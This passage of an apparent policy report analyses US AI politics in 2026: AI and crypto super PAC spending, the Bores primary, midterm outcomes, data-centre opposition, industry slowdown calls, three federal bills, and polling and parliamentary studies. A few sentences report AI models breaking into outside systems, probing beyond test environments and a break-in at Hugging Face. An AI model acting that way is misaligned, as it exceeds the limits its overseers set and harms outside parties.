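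Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, followed some months later. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because money given for one purpose can free up other donors' money for another.

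Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. They copied this model from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake raises a large sum, spends it against candidates who oppose the industry and supports friendly ones in either party. A company that backs only one party has no allies in power when that party loses. It also has little hope of getting a law passed, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and neither party has had that many seats since early 2010.

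In a safe district the primary decides who goes to Congress, and a few million dollars can have more effect there than in a national contest between the parties. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count. Much of the AI money therefore went towards influencing which kind of Democrat or Republican would win a seat.

In the climate debate, the Global Climate Coalition's money went overwhelmingly to Republicans, which gave the party a stake in the industry's position and gave Democrats a reason to attack it. Political spending on AI has gone to both sides, which makes the parties less likely to divide in the same way.

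Other groups took sides, however. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes how the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement in Kansas promoting AI and warning that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent money against a Republican in North Carolina.

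The total also depends on who counts as an AI donor. The Fulcrum's opinion article *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026) puts Musk's spending at about six times that of all the AI super PACs combined. Musk owns a leading AI company but has supported AI safety legislation, and there is no sign that AI policy was the main reason for his donations. Counting his donations would make AI money look far more Republican without helping to explain the dispute over AI rules.

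### The Bores primary

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, elects Democrats by wide margins, so the June 2026 Democratic primary in effect chose its next representative. One candidate was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total for the two networks slightly lower, at $21.3 million. On either count, the race took about two fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

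Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. The result is not strong evidence that Leading the Future caused his defeat. Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost. Lasher, like Bores, campaigned on AI safety, so voters were choosing between two candidates who wanted rules for AI. Lasher also had the advantage of support from the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, whose aide he had once been.

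A campaign on the Fairshake model is meant partly to frighten other politicians. A state legislator considering a law like the RAISE Act can see that it may bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. But the fear does not seem to have lasted. California passed more AI laws that September, and by December members of Congress had proposed stricter rules than any Bores had written.

The larger effect may have been on the super PACs. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

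### AI money and crypto money in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Press accounts often combine AI and crypto super PACs, which together spent about $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto groups and $79 million from AI groups. Molly White, who tracks this spending, found on the morning after the election that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by then. The table separates AI spending from crypto spending in those races.

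| Race | AI money | Crypto money | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | None listed | More than $64 million for Jon Husted (R) | Sherrod Brown (D) |
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Wisconsin, 1st District | None listed | $1.9 million for Bryan Steil (R) | Mitchell Berman (D) |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | $810,000 for Rogers | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
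| Texas, Senate | None listed | $1.4 million for Ken Paxton (R) | James Talarico (D) |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | None listed | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | $700,000 for Hinson | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | None listed | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | More than $200,000 for Marques | Shomari Figures (D) |
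| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, then $612,000 against her | None listed | Don Davis (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | About $13.9 million for Ricketts | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Colorado, 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary, $600,000 against his opponent | None listed | Manny Rutinel (D) |

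AI groups put money into nine of these races. Their candidates lost six and won two, and in the ninth, in North Carolina, rival AI groups spent on opposite sides. But the groups put only about $7 million behind the six losers, roughly a tenth of what they spent on the whole election. Most of the best-known losses were suffered by crypto groups, and the Ohio race alone accounts for about six sevenths of the money White counts on the losing side.

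The results are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy. All six losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, and at least one of them, Rogers, had said during the campaign that AI development must slow. The AI groups also disagreed with each other. Public First, which wants stricter rules, backed the loser in Alabama and opposed the loser in Colorado.

The super PACs describe their record more favourably. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so its overall win rate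 would also overstate its success.

Stan reports that Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is generous, since the network lost its own largest contest, in New York, and also backed Republicans who lost. The evidence supports at most the conclusions that AI money could not save unpopular candidates and that a candidate could run against an AI-funded opponent without suffering for it.

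### Data centres

Andrews, the winner in South Carolina, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Data centres are large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, using a great deal of electricity, water and land. On the day of the congressional elections, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) says this opposition helped shape key races. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

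The issue unites people who disagree about most other things. A rural conservative may resent an outside company that takes farmland and wins a tax exemption, while a progressive in the next county may worry about emissions and corporate power. Both may expect higher electricity bills. They can vote the same way on whether to let a company build on a given site without having a view on whether AI could escape human control.

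Local opposition has some weaknesses as a basis for AI policy. A measure appears on the ballot only where somebody has organised to put it there, so 40 out of 41 overstates how opposed the whole country is. A person can use a chatbot every day and still not want a data centre next door. Stopping one building doesn't affect what a company does with the models it trains elsewhere. AI safety advocates who rely on this movement may lose its supporters once a developer offers to pay for its own power supply.

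The issue may become partisan. In September 2026 Trump blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for rising concern about data centres and AI risk, and promised not to hinder the industry's growth. Democrats now have an election result that suggests the subject wins votes. But data-centre rules are one of the few subjects that Trump's order proposed leaving largely to the states, and Republican candidates have a strong incentive to keep it that way where data centres are unpopular.

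### The slowdown calls and China

The argument over who should regulate AI changed in September 2026, when AI companies themselves began to ask for a slower pace. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and co-founders, had signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat. Early in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were racing towards AI that improves itself. In the same weeks several companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems during tests.

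Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. Altman agreed the same day and said he would match the commitment. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without making commitments. On 25 September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

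Companies have difficulty slowing down together without help from the government because competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI within days, alleging that the slowdown was such an agreement. The companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration said the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, advised worried companies to slow themselves down, but this is difficult because a company loses ground if it slows down alone and risks a lawsuit if it does so together with its rivals.

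Trump's December 2025 order already contained his main reason for refusing to slow the industry. In it, he described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and argued that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The adversary his supporters usually mean is China. The argument has force, because a limit that applied only to American companies could let Chinese ones take the lead. It is weaker against *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for an international effort, because it is mainly an argument against rules that only one country follows.

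The administration's own policy on chips made the argument harder to defend. In the same month as the order, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues' November review. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Members of both parties disagreed, and a scandal that autumn over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset strengthened their push for stricter export controls. Republicans who oppose a slowdown because of the race with China therefore often want more regulation of chip companies.

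Trump also softened his position. Earlier in September he had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", but on 29 September he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee them, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The promises were voluntary, but the White House has since pressed the companies to keep them, and its new Super Intelligence Force gave them until 31 December to hire auditors. The Justice Department created its own task force to coordinate cases involving AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

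Congress did less. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. Over the summer, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees without reaching a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call attributed the delay partly to Trump's opposition to regulation (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

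### Three federal bills in December 2026

The bills that members of both parties had sponsored in the summer were moderate. The first version of the FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, the same six who had released the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under that version, the largest developers would have published risk frameworks, reported incidents and hired independent auditors. The bill defined catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as SB 53. Obernolte presented it as a way to give developers "clear rules of the road", and the sponsors promised in their summary to replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

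On the same day, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). California's SB 1047 included a similar requirement.

By early December members of Congress had gone much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

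| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | A developer must obtain approval | Models must meet the government's standards, and the commerce secretary may block a release |
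| Further powers | The least prescriptive of the three | A licensing system | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would change the most for developers. Under SB 1047, the state would have had to show that a company had broken a safety rule. The SAFE AI Act would make a company liable when its model did something unintended that harmed an outsider, so it would probably have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, order a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of its research. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

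The act's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in mid-2027, it would not fully apply until the end of 2028.

Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies, and praised the companies for "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The MONITOR Act's licensing system is closer to Trump's practice than the parties' language suggests. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Licensing gives the public a clear point at which someone can refuse a release. It also lets the president decide which companies may release their products, a power that Democrats might regret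 under Trump and Republicans might regret under his successor.

The sponsors' comments on the SAFE AI Act show how two parties can support one bill for different reasons. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants companies to show that they have "done their homework", and stresses that the bill leaves Utah free to set its own safeguards. Protecting state laws had been a reason to vote against a Republican provision in July 2025, and by December 2026 it was a reason for a Republican to support a federal safety bill.

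But dropping pre-emption may also have lost the bill Republican votes. The first FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards and had three Republican sponsors. The revised one leaves stronger state laws in place and has none, although Trahan says talks with Obernolte continue. The industry and many Republicans wanted national uniformity in return for accepting rules, and the Democrats have withdrawn that offer.

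The industry is divided too. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the first FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. After AI safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's chief executive had given $1 million to Public First, but the company was asking Washington for less than many AI safety advocates wanted.

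The new Congress meets in January 2027. With 56 senators, Democrats will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if they hold 259 House seats, 31 Republicans there. They also have to agree on which committee should lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their powers. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer has not taken a position.

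### Opposite sides or divided parties

The two parties have not yet taken opposite sides on AI, but their leaders have started to. Trump calls concern about AI a left-wing cause, Republican senators have blocked safety bills, and Democrats have campaigned against the industry and won. Similar party cues moved strong Democrats and strong Republicans apart during the Kyoto debate.

Below the leadership, Republicans are more openly divided than Democrats. The governors and attorneys general who fought the moratorium still objected after Trump signed his order. Florida, a Republican state, has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety measures. In an article for the newsletter Transformer, Moran urged Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. But few Republicans have sponsored federal AI bills. The FRONTIER,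 Kill Switch and SAFE AI bills have had five Republican sponsors between them, in a House with more than 170 Republicans.

Democrats now mostly agree that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, but they disagree about how. Some have changed their positions quickly. In about half a year, Trahan went from a draft that suspended state laws for three years to a bill that leaves them alone. That change brought Democrats closer together and moved them further from the Republicans who had worked with them.

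The split is therefore partly about the president. A Republican who wants rules has to oppose Trump in public, and few members of Congress do that on a subject their voters rank below prices or immigration. Some Republicans may support a safety bill only when doing so carries little political risk, as it did in July 2025, when 99 senators voted against the moratorium. The Democrats' victory also creates a danger, because any AI law that reaches the floor in 2027 will be a Democratic leadership bill, as the energy tax was in 1993. If Obernolte, Maloy and Moran vote against it, the parties will have divided over AI for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous each party thinks it is.

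## What voters and parliaments think about AI

The leaders of the two American parties began to take opposite sides on AI in 2026, but their voters have not clearly followed. Most Democrats and most Republicans worry about AI and want the government to require safeguards. By the autumn they differed more over whether AI is moving too fast, and a great deal over how President Trump has handled it. It is hard to tell how long this split will last, because pollsters seldom ask the same question twice and small changes in wording can produce very different gaps between the parties.

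### Wide agreement on safeguards

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on a poll published that October by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. While 64% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. Only about half of all respondents said promoting innovation was that important.

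Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 9% were opposed, too few to make up a majority of either party. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

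*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, describes a June poll in which likely voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. In the same poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support for export controls was 11 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and pre-emption of state AI laws was the least popular proposal. The institute has reason to ask questions that favour its cause, and an off switch is easy to like, but pollsters without that interest have also found small gaps between the parties. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans thought AI at least somewhat risky for society.

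### Where the parties differ

The gap between the parties widens when pollsters ask how strongly people feel. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53% of Democrats, but only 29% of Republicans, called the risks of AI very serious. The Wisconsin result is consistent with this because it combines mild and strong worry. For example, 85% of each party could see some risk even if 55% of one party and 25% of the other called it very serious.

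Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast, but the size of the gap varies by poll. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said so. Earlier, at the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Democrats also worry more about their own jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found early in the year that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans feared losing work to AI. The gap on regulation is moderate. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Cobb County Courier, December 2025) reported that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict rules. It added that party has no significant effect after adjusting for characteristics such as age, income and ideology. But ideology and party overlap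 heavily in the United States, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the effect of party. Candidates face the unadjusted 12-point gap among voters.

The widest partisan gap by far concerns the president. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety before innovation, while 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy.

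| Question | When | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | July 2026 | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
| The most powerful systems need an off switch (AI Policy Institute) | June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| Safety comes before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
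| AI needs strict regulation (Cobb County Courier) | December 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| Worried about losing work to AI, employed people only (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Early 2026 | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, in Fortune) | October 2026 | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |
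| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 points |

Many Republican voters had not made up their minds about Trump's AI policy in the week he was denouncing the "doomers". In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans were unsure what to think of it, compared with 10% of Democrats. Only 28% of Republicans thought Trump put safety first, although 73% wanted safety first themselves. Some of these voters may come round to his view of AI and others may hold the issue against him, but the poll can't show which is more likely.

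### Slowing down and China

Voters look much more divided when a question mentions a rival country. In the Politico poll of September 2026, respondents split over whether to slow AI development at the risk of falling behind other countries, although 63% thought AI might destroy humanity. Goddard notes that Trump's voters in particular prioritised staying ahead of other countries, including China.

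Other pollsters found large majorities for caution. When Quinnipiac offered four views of what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents chose the most cautious, to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose slowing down. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing China.

The questions differ mainly in the downside of caution they present. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards mentioned slower development, which would do most people no harm they would notice. Fox contrasted careful development with a race, and few people like the sound of a race. Politico asked about falling behind, which sounds like a defeat. The same person could reasonably support safety standards, dislike the idea of a race and still refuse to let China win one. That person might accept a slowdown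 if China also agreed to it.

In the United States, party differences over AI policy follow older disagreements. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans thought it highly important for AI policy to help the country compete with China, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think so. Republicans also cared more about economic growth, and Democrats more about the environment. These disagreements could divide people who are equally afraid of AI.

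### Which party voters trust on AI

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%. The New York Times/Siena poll of mid-September gave Republicans a lead of 42% to 40%, but a week later Rasmussen Reports found a significant Democratic advantage. The AP-NORC poll in October found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

Some of this variation is due to chance. The margin of error on a lead is nearly twice the margin on a single percentage. In a poll of about 1,000 voters, a two-point Republican lead is consistent with anything from a three-point Democratic lead to a seven-point Republican lead.

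Question wording could explain much of the rest. In the Fox poll, 97% of voters named a party, compared with only 82% in the New York Times/Siena poll. When a question presses people to choose, those with no real view guess, and in 2026 their guesses probably favoured the more popular party. AP-NORC's result suggests that many people will choose neither party when they can.

The surrounding questions can also affect the answers. Rasmussen Reports also asked whether the government needs to regulate AI or should "stay out of the way", and 64% chose regulation. A voter who has just thought about rules may favour the party that talks more about them, while one who has been comparing the parties on the economy and immigration may think of growth or China instead.

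The Republican lead is still notable because AI was the only issue in the New York Times/Siena poll on which the party was ahead. According to Rothschild, Democrats led by seven points on both the economy and immigration, so voters were not simply favouring the same party on every issue. Despite the overall tie, the results also differed widely by age. Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 points among those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, young people were also more worried about the speed of AI than people over 60. If the parties do divide over AI, age may be part of the reason.

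### Has the gap grown?

The longest series of polls on AI comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a blog's copy of Pew's text, reports that Republicans were at first more concerned than Democrats. By June 2025 the two parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. The partisan gap over environmental spending, by contrast, widened after 1990.

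That series ends before the events of 2026, and the parties may have been crossing over towards a new gap. A similar reversal happened on trust in regulation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats doubted the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans did. Yet Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI, a figure largely unchanged since 2023.

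The change of president in January 2025 probably explains the reversal, since people tend to trust a government run by their own party. If concern about AI also depends on which party governs, Democrats may worry more partly because Trump is in charge. Their concern could ease under a Democratic president while Republicans' rose. The gap would then be unstable, unlike the one over climate change, which widened steadily.

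Democratic and Republican local officials in the US moved closer together on AI regulation between 2022 and 2023, the only period for which there is evidence. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys of 524 elected officials in towns, cities and counties in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects up to 2100. In 2022 they were evenly divided over whether these would be good or bad, and a year later 55% expected bad effects and 22% good ones.

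Like the state legislators of 2021, these officials agreed more about the dangers of AI than about how to address them. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI, but Democrats supported a wider range of policies, including audits of hiring software and regulation to make AI systems safe and fair. The two waves were only a year apart, and the second came well before national party leaders took sides.

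The best evidence that the partisan gap is growing comes from 2026 polls on the pace of AI. The share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly has been steady, at 63% in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and 64% in October in AP-NORC's poll. But the partisan gap was five points in YouGov's June poll and about 25 in AP-NORC's, with most of the difference coming from Republicans. This is what one would expect if voters were sorting themselves by party instead of becoming more worried. The timing also fits, since Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a hoax in September.

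These polls are hard to compare because different organisations ran them, with different samples and wording. Fox found in the spring that Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast, so YouGov's June gap may have been unusually small. Party totals also don't show whether Republicans changed their minds or people worried about AI left the party. If AP-NORC asks the question again in 2027, the result will be better evidence of change than any comparison between pollsters.

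Whether voters follow their leaders also depends on how firmly they hold their views. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in early summer. It found that 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents put AI among their two most important issues. Parties can more easily change beliefs that people don't act on. In a November exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but that question named the subject, while the earlier one had voters weigh AI against all other issues.

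### How news outlets cover the risks

Partisan news could divide voters even if both sides remain worried about AI, because they may worry about different things. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find articles describing harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort it into one of seven categories. When they checked a sample by hand, the model's sorting scored 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

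For the United States, 7,893 articles from 69 outlets were divided by political leaning, based on ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table gives the share of articles that covered each of the most common risks. An article could cover several.

| Type of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the economy, society or environment | 36.7% | 25.7% |
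| Malicious use of AI | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but they meant something different by it. They complained that chatbots favoured the left or that an image generator had portrayed America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. On misuse, right-leaning outlets feared that the government would make AI "woke", while left-leaning ones feared far-right propaganda. Readers of both could agree that AI is biased but want opposite laws, as the Trump administration's attack on Colorado's discrimination law showed.

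In coverage of AI system failures, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about unreliable products. Allaham and colleagues found politicised language in stories about bias and misuse, but none in this coverage. AI safety advocates may find this pattern useful.

The right-leaning group is small (about 460 articles) and doesn't represent conservative news as a whole. Outlets that lean only slightly to the right covered economic and social harm more than any other group (40.2%). The researchers could collect only freely available articles, which excludes many newspapers with paywalls. They did not test how the coverage affected readers.

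### A choice experiment in seven countries

Outside the United States, left and right often want similar things from AI regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters to them.

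Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

- the aim was either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation;
- either governments or technology firms would write the rules;
- the rules would be either national or international.

A computer assigned these features at random, so safety and innovation proposals were the same on average apart from their aim. People picked the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. If they chose safety proposals more often, the aim must have been the reason.

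Safety had by far the largest effect. People chose proposals that aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation (roughly 56% of the time against 44%), counting pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose safety about six times in ten. People also preferred government rules to company rules, and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each.

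People in Britain, Germany and the United States had the strongest preference for safety. British respondents also preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones. Their average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.4 among Americans. Respondents in every country surveyed except China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference.

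Left–right ideology made little difference. Lundgren and Tallberg placed people on this scale based on their views on income equality, public ownership and the role of government. They had predicted that people on the left would favour government rules more, but found only modest differences. Ideology did not predict general support for regulation either. People's views of AI mattered more, and those who saw it as risky or unpredictable were more likely to choose safety. People with high incomes, university education and professional jobs cared less about safety. Legislators tend to come from that group, so they may underestimate how much their voters want safety.

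This is good evidence that AI need not divide left from right, but weaker evidence about parties. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology, not party support, and a party cue can move voters whose broader views are the same. They also pooled the seven countries to compare left and right, which could hide a division in one of them. The proposals carried no politician's name, and an American who chose the safety proposal might have chosen differently if Trump had endorsed the other one.

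### Enabling and regulating in 33 parliaments

Politicians do divide along party lines, at least over AI and work. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched these for AI terms in many languages, accepting many false matches to miss as little as possible, and found 19,411 speeches. They then used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI with work, including jobs, wages, skills and surveillance by employers.

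The model gave each speech two kinds of label. One was the diagnosis, meaning whether the speaker presented AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both. The other was the response the speaker wanted:

- enabling, such as investment in AI or help for firms to adopt it;
- regulating, such as limits on surveillance, a say for workers or a ban;
- training for workers;
- compensation, such as income support.

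Chueri and Törnberg did not give the model the speakers' party affiliations. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded, the model matched the person's judgement of whether a speech concerned AI and work 97.8% of the time, and scored about 0.9 out of 1 on the labels. Agreement on relevance fell to 85.8% on a deliberately difficult set of speeches. The researchers then grouped parties into seven families and compared them, allowing for differences between countries and years.

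| Party family | Diagnosis | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about nine speeches in ten, opportunity in fewer than one in three | Regulating |
| Greens | More often threat than opportunity | Evenly split between enabling and regulating |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally often | Enabling, with a large minority for regulating |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | Opportunity in 80–86% of speeches, threat in about a third | Enabling |

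Of the responses to AI that parliamentary speakers proposed, 55.2% were about enabling it, 21.8% regulating it, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensation. Economists have usually expected automation to lead to arguments about compensating people who lose out, but parliaments have argued about whether to speed up AI or restrain it. Parties disagree less about training, which every party family proposed at a similar rate.

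When radical-right parties discuss AI, they mostly talk about national competitiveness, as other right-wing parties do. This is unexpected, because earlier research found that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for these parties, so they could have attacked AI as a danger to workers. American populists such as Steve Bannon have done so.

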